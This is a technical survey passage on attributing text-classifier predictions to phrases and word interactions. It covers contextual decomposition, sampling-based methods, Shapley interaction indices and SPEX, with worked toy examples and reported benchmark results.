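Methods such as SHAP and LIME probe a model by running it on many masked versions of a text. Splitting words more finely creates more units to test, usually with the same number of runs. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats this as a problem of information. Each run provides a limited number of bits about which units matter, so a method needs enough runs to distinguish the correct set of units from every other possible set.

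If k of d units matter and every set of k units is equally likely at the start, identifying the right one takes $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits. With at most C bits per query, the number of queries T has to satisfy:

$$T \ge \frac{1}{C}\log_2\binom{d}{k}$$

Below this limit, no method can identify the set reliably, however much computing power it has. Karakaya and Ercetin also show that the best possible method succeeds above the limit if it can make enough queries and the model's output is a sum of separate effects plus random noise.

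A text of 20 words has 1,140 possible sets of three words, so identifying the three that matter takes 10.2 bits. If a tokenizer splits every word in half, the text has 40 tokens, and identifying three important ones takes 13.3 bits, or 31% more. If both halves of the three words matter, the method has to identify six tokens, which takes 21.9 bits, more than twice the original amount.

Estimating a score for every unit takes more queries than finding the few important ones. If the required precision and the information per query stay the same, the minimum number of queries for scoring every unit grows at least in proportion to the number of units. By this estimate, explaining a Hindi text for GPT-2 could take around eight times as many queries as explaining an English text with the same number of characters.

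Karakaya and Ercetin support the theory with simulations and an image cut into regions. Using 300 queries, they recovered the important area well when there were far fewer than 150 regions, but recovery failed as the number approached 300. The model in this test only added up the brightness of the pixels in a face, with random noise. They extend the theory to text only by analogy and leave experiments on text to future work. A real language model may give more or less information per query when the units are smaller, and many users only need roughly correct scores.

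The calculation for text also assumes that the method has no information about which tokens belong together. In this example, a method that merges the pieces of each word before masking chooses among the same 1,140 sets whether the tokenizer produces 20 tokens or 40, but it gives no separate scores for the pieces. A user who needs those scores can first find the important words and then use the remaining queries on their pieces.

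## Scoring a phrase separately from its context

Suppose a sentiment classifier scores "bad" alone at −2, "not" alone at −0.5 and "not bad" at +1, where positive scores favour the label "positive". The separate word scores total −2.5, so combining the words adds 3.5, which belongs to neither word alone. If the two word scores had to add up to +1 and "bad" kept its −2, "not" would get +3, making a mildly negative word look like strong praise. Scoring "not bad" as one unit avoids this problem, but the rest of the review also affects the phrase's contribution, so the definition of the score must specify how to treat that context.

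One can ask what the phrase does alone, what the output loses when someone removes the phrase from one particular text, or what it contributes on average over many texts. The answers differ even for a very simple model. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence for the positive label and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. "Not bad" supplies 2, and the rest of the review supplies −1. Alone, the phrase produces an output of 2. In the review, the output is 1 with the phrase and 0 without it, so removing it costs only 1. The table adds three other contexts:

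| Evidence from the rest of the text | Output with "not bad" | Output without it | Effect of removal | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the four contexts are equally likely, the average effect of removal is 1.25. The last column comes from the method described next.

### Contextual decomposition

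Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, set out to measure what a phrase contributes by itself. Their method, contextual decomposition (CD), explains LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was standard for text before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a memory, the cell state $c_t$, and an output, the hidden state $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

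Here $g_t$ is the proposed new content and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gates f, i and o contain numbers between 0 and 1 that control, respectively, how much old memory stays, how much new content enters and how much memory reaches the hidden state. The network computes $g_t$ and all three gates from the current word and the previous hidden state.

CD splits every state into a part β due to the phrase alone and a remainder γ, which includes any joint effects of the phrase and other words:

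$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

Both parts start at zero, and the method carries them through each operation of the network.

Linear layers are easy to split, because multiplying the hidden state by a matrix V gives Vβ + Vγ. The current word's embedding counts towards the phrase if the word is in it and towards the remainder otherwise. CD keeps the bias, a constant that the layer adds, as a separate term for now.

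Activations such as tanh are harder, because tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. CD therefore gives each of the two to four terms inside an activation its Shapley value. For an activation σ with only two terms, the phrase gets:

$$\beta' = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta)-\sigma(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the phrase alone, and the second is the effect of removing it. In the review above they are 2 and 1, so the phrase gets 1.5. The remainder gets −0.5, and the two scores add up to the output of 1. When one term is a bias, Murdoch and colleagues use only the orders that begin with the bias, because this improved their results.

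#### Who gets the joint terms

Gates multiply one sum by another, which produces terms that mix the phrase with its context. Suppose that one entry of the input gate is 0.8, made up of 0.3 from the phrase, 0.4 from other words and 0.1 from the bias. The matching entry of the new content is 0.3, made up of 0.5 from the phrase and −0.2 from other words. Their product is 0.24, and CD divides it as follows:

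| Part of the gate × part of the new content | Value | CD assigns it to |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase × phrase | 0.15 | Phrase |
| Bias × phrase | 0.05 | Phrase |
| Phrase × other words | −0.06 | Remainder |
| Other words × phrase | 0.20 | Remainder |
| Other words × other words | −0.08 | Remainder |
| Bias × other words | −0.02 | Remainder |

The phrase gets a score of 0.20. The two terms that involve both the phrase and other words total 0.14, and the network doesn't determine how to assign them. Assigning both to the phrase would raise its score to 0.34, the amount the product would fall if the phrase were absent. Assigning half of their total to the phrase would give 0.27, its Shapley value. The score can therefore measure the phrase alone, the effect of removing it, or something in between, depending on how these terms are assigned. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds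 on CD, identifies this choice as one source of error in the method.

CD treats the forget gate the same way. Memory of the phrase stays in β to the extent that the phrase itself or the bias keeps the gate open. Any part of that memory kept because of a later word, such as "but", moves to the remainder. CD leaves the output gate whole and multiplies both parts of the memory by it. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting this gate too didn't improve the results.

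After the last word, multiplying β by the classifier's weights W gives the phrase's score, $W\beta_T$. This score is the phrase's contribution to the logit, and it and the remainder's score add up to the whole logit.

### Phrases that disagree with the review

In the phrase "used to be my favorite", CD gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. The four other methods Murdoch and colleagues tried rated "favorite" as neutral or negative, although a simple word-counting model of the same reviews ranks it among the most positive words.

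To test this more widely, Murdoch and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of phrases as well as whole reviews. The phrases come from parse trees, which divide each sentence into nested grammatical parts. They looked for phrases that made up between one third and two thirds of a review and had the opposite label. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. CD reached 0.74, compared with 0.61 for gradient times input, 0.58 for removal and 0.33 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

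This test favours methods that measure a phrase alone, because the labels describe the phrase, not its role in the review. A network may have learned that praise early in a sentence often comes before a complaint. A negative score for the praise would then differ from the label but describe the network correctly.

CD had less of an advantage for single words. Murdoch and colleagues compared word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression model, which gives each word a fixed weight. On SST, the correlation was 0.76 for CD and 0.72 for integrated gradients. On Yelp reviews, it was 0.52 for CD and 0.56 for an earlier decomposition method by Murdoch.

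### The objection that context gets back in

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) points out that CD scores still depend on the words around the phrase. The second bracket of the activation rule contains γ, which comes from those words. In the table of four contexts, "not bad" always supplies the same evidence, but its CD score ranges from 1 to 2.

Scoring a phrase separately from its context matters most when measuring the effect of combining two parts. For "not bad", that effect is the score of the phrase minus the separate scores of "not" and "bad". If the score of "bad" already reflects the "not" in front of it, the subtraction no longer isolates the effect of the combination.

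A later version, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which also arranges phrases in a tree, simplifies the activation rule to β′ = σ(β), which no longer includes γ. Context still affects the phrase's score through the bias, because ACD divides each bias in proportion to the magnitudes of the two parts' contributions. If the phrase contributes 2 to a neuron, it gets two thirds of the bias when the context contributes −1 but only two fifths when the context contributes −3.

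Jin and colleagues propose averaging the context out. They define the importance of a phrase p as the expected change in the output when it disappears, with the N words around it replaced by random plausible words:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\big[s(x_{-\delta};\hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta}\setminus p;\hat{x}_\delta)\big]$$

Here s is the classifier's score, $x_{-\delta}$ is the text without those N neighbouring words, and $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a set of replacements for them. For example, to score "very" in "The film is very interesting" with its immediate neighbours replaced, one would draw new words for "is" and "interesting" several times and measure the effect of masking "very" each time.

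#### Sampling and occlusion

Sampling and occlusion (SOC) applies this definition directly. A language model proposes K sets of neighbouring words that fit the phrase and the rest of the text. For each resulting text $x^{(k)}$, SOC runs the classifier with the phrase in place and again with padding tokens instead, then averages the differences:

$$\phi_{\text{SOC}}(p) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(x^{(k)}) - s(x^{(k)} \text{ with } p \text{ padded})\big]$$

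If the sampled contexts were the four in the earlier table, "not bad" would score 1.25 whichever review it came from. SOC needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs.

#### Sampling and contextual decomposition

Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) averages inside the network instead. It runs the sampled texts through the classifier and records the input $h^{(k)}$ that each activation receives. As it carries β through the layers, it replaces CD's activation rule with:

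$$\beta' = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\sigma(h^{(k)}) - \sigma(h^{(k)}-\beta)\big]$$

Each bracket is the effect of removing the phrase's part from one activation in one sampled context. SCD treats the products in an LSTM the same way, so the phrase receives all the joint terms that CD leaves in the remainder. In the gate example, the phrase would get 0.34 in that context, before averaging over the other contexts. SCD and SOC give the same result for a single activation but generally differ in a deep network, because SCD averages at every activation and SOC averages only at the output.

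Both methods still depend partly on the context because they leave words more than N places from the phrase unchanged. However, Jin and colleagues found that correlations stopped improving once N was large. In long texts, evidence outside the sampled region may already determine the prediction, so removing the phrase changes little. For such texts, Jin and colleagues suggest replacing the removal step in SOC with Shapley values.

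Averaging also changes what the score describes, from the phrase's effect in one review to its average effect across contexts. When the rest of the review supplies −3, removing "not bad" has no effect, yet its average score is still 1.25. Someone who wants to know why the classifier rejected that review needs the phrase's effect there, which is 0.

### Correlations with phrase labels

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on LSTMs and fine-tuned BERT models, using 20 samples of 10 neighbouring words. They compared phrase scores with human sentiment labels that they had not used to train the classifiers. These labels came from SST-2, the two-class version of SST. They compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear model, and also ran the word tests on Yelp reviews and TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, places and organisations.

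| Method | SST-2 phrases: BERT | LSTM | SST-2 words: BERT | LSTM | Yelp words: BERT | LSTM | TACRED words: BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| CD | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
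| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The "phrase alone" method gives the classifier only the phrase and uses the classifier's output as the score. GradSHAP combines integrated gradients with SHAP and produces additive word scores.

SOC and SCD beat CD in every column, and the gap is much larger for BERT than for the LSTM. But on phrases, their advantage over simpler methods is modest. With the LSTM, running the phrase alone does about as well as either of them. With BERT, only SOC is clearly ahead. GradSHAP nearly equals SCD there, even though it is additive and cannot represent the 3.5 that belongs to "not bad" as a combination. This is probably because most phrases in a parse tree contain no negation or other reversal, so adding up word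 scores already gives roughly the right sentiment. Comparing the methods only on phrases whose label has the opposite sign to the sum of their word scores would reveal more about how they handle composition.

Jin and colleagues also tried drawing contexts from real training texts instead of a language model. This gave the best word correlations on Yelp, 0.73 for BERT and 0.91 for the LSTM. It did worse on phrases (0.47 and 0.50), because many long phrases never occur in the training texts. Replacing the neighbouring words with padding instead of sampled words lowered the correlations for BERT on SST-2, which supports using realistic contexts.

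Like the Turkish morpheme test, these correlations measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

### Groups taken from a parse tree

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, use gradients to score groups of tokens, with a parse tree supplying the groups. For each group S, the method measures how fast the output changes in the direction of that group's embeddings, and averages this along the path used by integrated gradients:

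$$g(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big)\cdot u_S\,d\alpha$$

The vector $u_S$ has length 1. It points from the baseline to the input for the tokens in S and is zero for all others. The method then turns these averages into shares d(S), and the score v(S) of a phrase is the sum of the shares of every group inside it, including its own:

$$d(S)=\frac{|g(S)|}{\sum_T |g(T)|}, \qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S} d(T)$$

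Both sums include only groups from the tree. If the shares are 0.1 for "not", 0.2 for "bad" and 0.3 for the pair, "not bad" scores 0.6.

Sikdar and colleagues chose axioms for the value of a group, not just for single inputs. No score is negative, the empty group scores 0 and the full text scores 1. Adding to a group never lowers its score, and a phrase scores at least as much as the sum of its parts' separate scores. All of these properties follow from adding up non-negative shares. Sikdar and colleagues applied the method to two text classifiers and three sentiment datasets, and report that it captured the effects of negation and conjunctions.

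Under this formula, a group can get a share even when its words do not interact. Every group uses the same path, so g(S) equals the sum of the group's integrated gradients divided by the length of its embedding difference. The pair "not bad" therefore gets a share of its own even in a model that simply adds the effects of the two words, whereas its dividend, as defined earlier, would be zero. The absolute value also removes the sign, so v(S) alone cannot show whether "not bad" raises or lowers the model's output for the review. The method needs little computation, because one integrated gradients calculation supplies the scores for every group.

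### An additive method for recurrent networks

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, take a simpler approach called REAT. It treats the hidden state as $h_t = \alpha_t\odot h_{t-1}+\tilde h_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the share of the old state that survives step t and $\tilde h_t$ is the new evidence. A phrase running from word q to word r in a text of T words then scores:

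$$S = W\Big[\Big(h_r - \prod_{j=q}^{r}\alpha_j\odot h_{q-1}\Big)\odot\prod_{k=r+1}^{T}\alpha_k\Big]$$

The inner bracket is what the phrase added to the state, and the last product is how much of that remains at the end. One run of the network gives the states needed for every phrase. The formula is exact for the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and approximate for the LSTM.

Du and colleagues motivate REAT with the phrase "not dislike", whose meaning word scores can miss. But REAT's word scores add up to exactly the phrase score, because the intermediate states cancel. The scores include the joint effect of "not" and "dislike" only because the network reads "dislike" after "not". Suppose the state starts at 0, moves to −0.2 after "not" and reaches 0.5 after "dislike". If half of the old state survives each step and W is 1, "not" scores −0.1 and "dislike" scores 0.6, so REAT attributes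 the whole reversal to "dislike".

Du and colleagues took 142 SST-2 reviews made of two clauses joined by "but" and deleted the part that each method scored highest. With REAT, the predicted probability fell by 0.311 for a GRU and 0.318 for an LSTM. The largest drops with any other method were 0.301 and 0.253, respectively.

### Using these methods on transformers

SOC works on transformers without modification. With 20 samples, it takes 40 runs of the classifier per phrase, in addition to sampling. A 20-word sentence has 39 words and phrases if every phrase in its parse tree has two parts, so scoring them all takes 1,560 runs. REAT doesn't work on transformers because it depends on a state that passes from word to word.

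Decomposition needs a rule for attention. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, extend CD by splitting only the value vectors, which hold the information that attention moves between positions. If position i gives position j a weight of $a_{ij}$, the phrase's part of the result is:

$$\beta_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\beta^v_j$$

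Scoring a phrase this way takes about one pass through the model. However, the attention weights come from the full text, so the words around the phrase still influence its score, and Jin and colleagues' objection applies here too. If "not" works by changing another token's attention to "bad", this rule treats the changed weights as fixed and assigns no credit for the change.

This method's highest-scoring phrases for a BERT sentiment classifier look sensible, such as "a deep and meaningful film" and "the movie fails". These are extreme cases, so they are little evidence of how well the method scores ordinary phrases or those whose parts conflict. Hsu and colleagues do not report correlations with the SST phrase labels, so it is unclear whether their rule avoids the poor results that Jin and colleagues obtained with CD on BERT.

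Newer decomposition methods also differ in how they handle joint terms. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compare several that divide the logit among the input tokens of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back from the output layer by layer, usually treats attention weights as constants. A variant called AttnLRP splits the score for each product equally between the attention weight and the value vector, so words that steer attention also receive part of the score. Both methods take about as much computation as a gradient calculation, but they score a phrase only as the sum of its token scores. Arras and colleagues test whether the scores point to the subject of a verb, which does not require a method to represent a reversal of meaning.

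*DePass* can treat several tokens as one component and follow it through the model in a single decomposed pass. It holds the attention weights and neuron activations fixed, and the component scores add up to the logit. The method divides each neuron's output with a softmax, so a component that adds a to the neuron's input gets a share proportional to $e^a$. A phrase's score therefore depends on how the tokens are grouped. Suppose two tokens of a phrase add 0 to a neuron's input and one other token adds 2. The two tokens still get 21% of the neuron's output if they are separate and 12% if they are merged. In tests on Llama 2 13B, removing the tokens that *DePass* ranked highest lowered the probability of the answer more than removing those that other methods ranked highest, but these tests ranked subwords, not phrases.

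*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes an example of how token methods still handle negation. The decisive words in a negative film review are "very little positive". Several methods put "positive" or a nearby token in their top 10% but missed the full phrase, while Grad-ELLM selected all three words. Highlighting all three is more useful to a reader than highlighting "positive" alone, but three high token scores do not show that "very little" reverses "positive", since three independent pieces of evidence could produce the same highlights. Scoring "positive" and "very little positive" separately with SOC would show whether the sign changes.

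## Measuring interactions between words

In the earlier sentiment example, "not bad" scored 3.5 more than the sum of the separate scores for "not" and "bad". That difference is the interaction between the two words. Only the interaction shows whether a phrase scores highly because of how its words combine or because it contains several words that each matter separately, a distinction that Naudot and colleagues point out.

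For two units i and j, the pairwise interaction is their effect together minus their separate effects, given a fixed set T of other units that are present:

$$\delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T)$$

As before, v(S) is the output when only the units in S are present. The interaction is zero if adding i changes the output by the same amount whether or not j is there. For larger sets, the formula extends by alternating signs:

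$$\delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L)$$

The result can depend heavily on T. In the toy model, the output is 1 for "help" with "##ful", −1 when "not" is also present, and 0 for every other combination. The interaction of "help" and "##ful" is therefore +1 without "not" and −1 with it. A single score for the pair has to combine these two numbers.

### Averaging over contexts

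The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens extended to sets of any size in 1999, takes a weighted average over all contexts. For a pair in a text of n units, with t for the number of units in T, it is:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}\;\delta_{ij}v(T)$$

These weights correspond to joining i and j into one unit, ordering it and the other units at random, and measuring the interaction between i and j when only the units before them are present. "Not" comes before the joined pair "help" and "##ful" in half of the orders, so their index is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0.

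Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep the two units separate in the random order and use only the units that come before both of them as the context. This gives different weights:

$$I^{\text{ST}}_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \binom{n-1}{t}^{-1}\delta_{ij}v(T)$$

"Not" comes before both "help" and "##ful" in a third of the orders, so the score for "help" and "##ful" is 2/3 × (+1) + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3. "Not" and "help" have an interaction of 0 without "##ful" and −2 with it, so their score is −2/3. The score for "not" and "##ful" is also −2/3. In this second-order version, each token's own score is its effect when added to an empty text, which is 0 for all three.

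The Shapley-Taylor scores add up to the total change in the output, −1. The Shapley interaction index doesn't guarantee this, because it gives half of a three-token dividend to each of its three pairs, or one and a half times the dividend in total. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a third, so the shares add up to the whole dividend.

### A third answer from regression

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a different property of Shapley values. If one tries to predict the output for every subset by adding up scores for the units present, ordinary Shapley values are the best fit under a particular weighting. Faith-Shap keeps that weighting and adds scores for interactions of up to ℓ units:

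$$\min_{\mathcal{E}} \sum_{S} \mu(S)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le \ell}\mathcal{E}_T\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The fit must be exact for the empty text and the full text, so these scores also add up to the total change. With ℓ = 2, the three indices have the following values for the toy model. For the Shapley interaction index, the first row contains the ordinary Shapley values.

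| | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not"; "help"; "##ful" | −2/3; −1/6; −1/6 | 0; 0; 0 | 1/3; 1/3; 1/3 |
| "help" with "##ful" | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| "not" with "help" | −1 | −2/3 | −1 |
| "not" with "##ful" | −1 | −2/3 | −1 |
| Sum of all scores | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Faith-Shap gives each token 1/3 even though none of them has any effect alone, but its predictions are closer overall than Shapley-Taylor's. It is off by 1/3 on each of the six subsets between the empty text and the full text, so its squared errors add up to 2/3. Shapley-Taylor predicts the three single tokens exactly but is off by 2/3 on each pair, so its squared errors add up to 4/3.

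### Why no single index is correct

Four conditions determine the Shapley value for single units: scores must add up to the change in the output, units with the same role must get the same score, units with no effect must get zero, and the scores for a sum of two functions must be the sum of their scores. Natural versions of these conditions for interactions allow many possible indices, so each proposal adds or drops a condition. The Shapley interaction index drops the requirement that scores add up to the change in the output. Shapley-Taylor keeps it and adds a rule that scores for sets smaller than the maximum size must not include any effect of larger sets. Faith-Shap also keeps it and requires the scores to give the best fit to the function's outputs.

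Each choice gives odd results for some functions. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a function that is 1 when at least half of its inputs are present. With three inputs, no input does anything alone and any two are enough, so the output seems to come entirely from interaction. Yet the Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair and −2 for all three inputs together. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. Computing Faith-Shap for the same function gives 0 for each pair and 1/3 for each input, so it too describes the function as if the inputs worked separately.

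Tsai and colleagues give an example in which Shapley-Taylor misses both individual contributions and interactions. A lone worker produces nothing, while a group of two or more produces 1 per person minus 0.2 for each pair, to account for pairs that work badly together. With 11 workers, the penalties for the 55 pairs cancel the entire output. Shapley-Taylor gives every worker and every pair a score of 0, because each worker produces nothing alone and all 11 together produce nothing. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the function.

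The choice therefore depends on what the scores are for. Shapley-Taylor suits a reader who wants to build up from what each word does alone, and Faith-Shap suits one who wants to predict how the model would respond to other deletions. The Shapley interaction index measures only a pair's average interaction across contexts, and the sum of its scores has no clear meaning.

All three indices agree on pairs when the function contains no joint effects of three or more units, but splitting words into subwords creates such effects. If "helpful" is one unit, the toy model has only two units, and every index gives "not" and "helpful" an interaction of −2. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also give "helpful" a score of 1 and "not" a score of 0. These values describe the classifier exactly, since "helpful" is favourable and "not" reverses it. The indices disagree in the table only because "helpful" is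 split into "help" and "##ful", which is a good reason to merge subwords before measuring interactions between words.

### Pairs in film reviews

Dhamdhere and colleagues calculated Shapley-Taylor scores for a convolutional network, an older type of text classifier, on 100 film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction due to negation amounted to 0.778 of the total change in the output. In a review that began "A crisp psychological drama", the interaction between "A" and "crisp" amounted to 0.48, although "A" had almost no effect on its own. The network had apparently learned that "crisp" is stronger praise at the start of a review, which a list of word scores would not show.

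Exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of words, so they first used integrated gradients to choose a few influential words and examined only those. This shortcut can discard words that interact. In the toy model with whole words, "helpful" has an integrated gradients score of 0 because its positive and negative effects cancel, so the shortcut would drop it and miss the interaction of −2.

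### Interactions from second derivatives

If one treats the integrated gradients score of input i as a new function and applies integrated gradients to that function, the result shows how much of i's contribution comes from another input j. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee call this method Integrated Hessians, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as the continuous counterpart of the discrete indices above. For two different inputs with baseline x′, working through the two steps gives:

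$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

For two tokens, one sums this over all pairs of their embedding dimensions. In the multilinear toy model, $F = hf - 2nhf$, the second derivative for "help" and "##ful" is 1 − 2n. The integral is 1/4 − 2/9 = 1/36, and counting both orders of the pair gives 1/18. The same calculation gives −4/9 for "not" and "help".

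The score for "not" with "help" is smaller in size than under the other indices, partly because the method also scores each input's interaction with itself. For a plain product of two inputs, both equal to 1, only half of the output is assigned to the interaction between them, and a quarter goes to each input's self-interaction. So a reader who looks only at pairs of different words will underestimate how much they depend on each other. Usefully, all the terms for one token add up to its integrated gradients score. For "help", the terms are 1/36, 1/36 and −2/9, which add up to −1/6.

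The calculation needs second derivatives at several points along the path. At each point, one pass multiplies the matrix of second derivatives by a single token's embedding difference, which gives that token's interactions with all the others. A text of 20 tokens with 50 points on the path therefore takes 1,000 passes, each requiring about as much computation as a few ordinary gradient calculations. The method also needs a smooth network. ReLU, a common activation function, consists of two straight lines joined at a corner, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the method misses the interactions ReLU creates. Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation solves this, but the scores then describe a slightly different network.

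### Finding groups before scoring them

Archipelago, a method from Tsang and colleagues (2020), separates detection from scoring. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, note, it consists of two parts, ArchDetect and ArchAttribute. ArchDetect looks at each pair in only two contexts, one with all the other units absent and one with all of them present. It squares the two interactions and takes their mean:

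$$\omega_{ij} = \tfrac12\Big[\big(\delta_{ij}v(\varnothing)\big)^2+\big(\delta_{ij}v(N\setminus\{i,j\})\big)^2\Big]$$

Because of the squares, opposite interactions cannot cancel. "Help" and "##ful" score 1 here, where the Shapley interaction index gave 0, and "not" scores 2 with either piece. Archipelago then joins the strongest pairs that share a unit into larger groups, and ArchAttribute gives each group its effect in an otherwise empty text:

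$$\phi(I) = v(I)-v(\varnothing)$$

In the toy model, the two pairs that include "not" have the strongest interactions. Because these pairs overlap, the method joins all three tokens into one group, "not helpful", with a score of −1. This may be the clearest result for a reader, since it shows a single phrase that counts against the text, but it no longer shows that "helpful" would have been favourable without "not".

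Detecting interactions among n units takes about n² + n + 2 model runs, because each of the two contexts requires running the model on the intact text, every single change and every pair of changes. That is 422 runs for 20 words and about 250,000 for 500 words. Using only two contexts keeps the number of runs from growing exponentially, but it can miss an interaction that appears only when some of the other words are present.

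ArchDetect can test words that aren't next to each other, which is useful because related words are often separated. Chen and colleagues give the example "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness", where "even" and "sorrow" are related. A method that scores only continuous spans would have to include "in moments of" as well.

### SPEX: interactions in texts of a thousand words

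A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and more than eight trillion sets of five words, so no method can test them all. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, rely on the assumption that only a few sets matter and that most of these are small. They write the output as a sum with one coefficient for every set K of words:

$$v(S) = \sum_{K}(-1)^{|S\cap K|}\,c_K$$

Each coefficient is added when S contains an even number of the words in K and subtracted when it contains an odd number. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. In the toy model, the coefficients are 1/4 for "not" alone and for all three tokens, −1/4 for "not" with "help" and for "not" with "##ful", and 0 for the other four sets. Simple formulas convert the coefficients into Shapley values or any of the three interaction indices without running the model again. Kang and colleagues search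 for these coefficients instead of dividends because small errors in the model outputs stay small in the coefficients, while calculating dividends can magnify them.

#### Choosing the masks

SPEX decides in advance which words to mask in each run. It draws eight random lists of words and combines them in every possible way, which produces 256 masked texts. A transform of the 256 outputs sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and gives the total of each bin. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient, and the bin's total is a good estimate of that coefficient's size.

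SPEX must then find out which words that coefficient belongs to. It runs the same 256 texts again after switching a chosen group of words, masking those it had kept and restoring those it had masked. The bin's total changes sign if the coefficient's set contains an odd number of the switched words. For example, if switching only "never" changes the total from 0.4 to −0.4, "never" is part of the interaction. Switching words one at a time would take a thousand repetitions for a thousand words. SPEX needs only about 50 because it chooses the groups with an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. The code also tolerates some wrong signs, which the small coefficients in the same bin can cause.

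SPEX does this with three independent sets of random lists. When it identifies a coefficient in one bin, it subtracts that coefficient from the matching bins in the other two sets. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, so SPEX keeps searching until it finds no more. For texts of 467 to 973 words, the procedure takes 39,168 model runs, all of which can run in parallel.

#### Results with and without interactions

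Kang and colleagues tested how well the recovered coefficients predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the output that each method predicted. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage, and HotpotQA questions require information from several articles. LIME scores words or sentences separately. The last column shows the best result from methods that list every interaction up to a chosen size, in the cases where Kang and colleagues could run them.

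| Data | Units per text | SPEX | LIME | Listing every interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
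| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX had a higher R² than LIME in every group, though by only 0.05 for DROP passages of 256 to 511 words. SHAP did far worse than either, with an R² of −17.31 on the longest reviews. This is weak evidence against Shapley values, because they are designed to add up to the output on the full text, and the test uses texts with about half the words missing. In a 1,000-word review, over 99% of random masks keep between 45% and 55% of the words. A high R² on such texts doesn't guarantee a good explanation of the full text.

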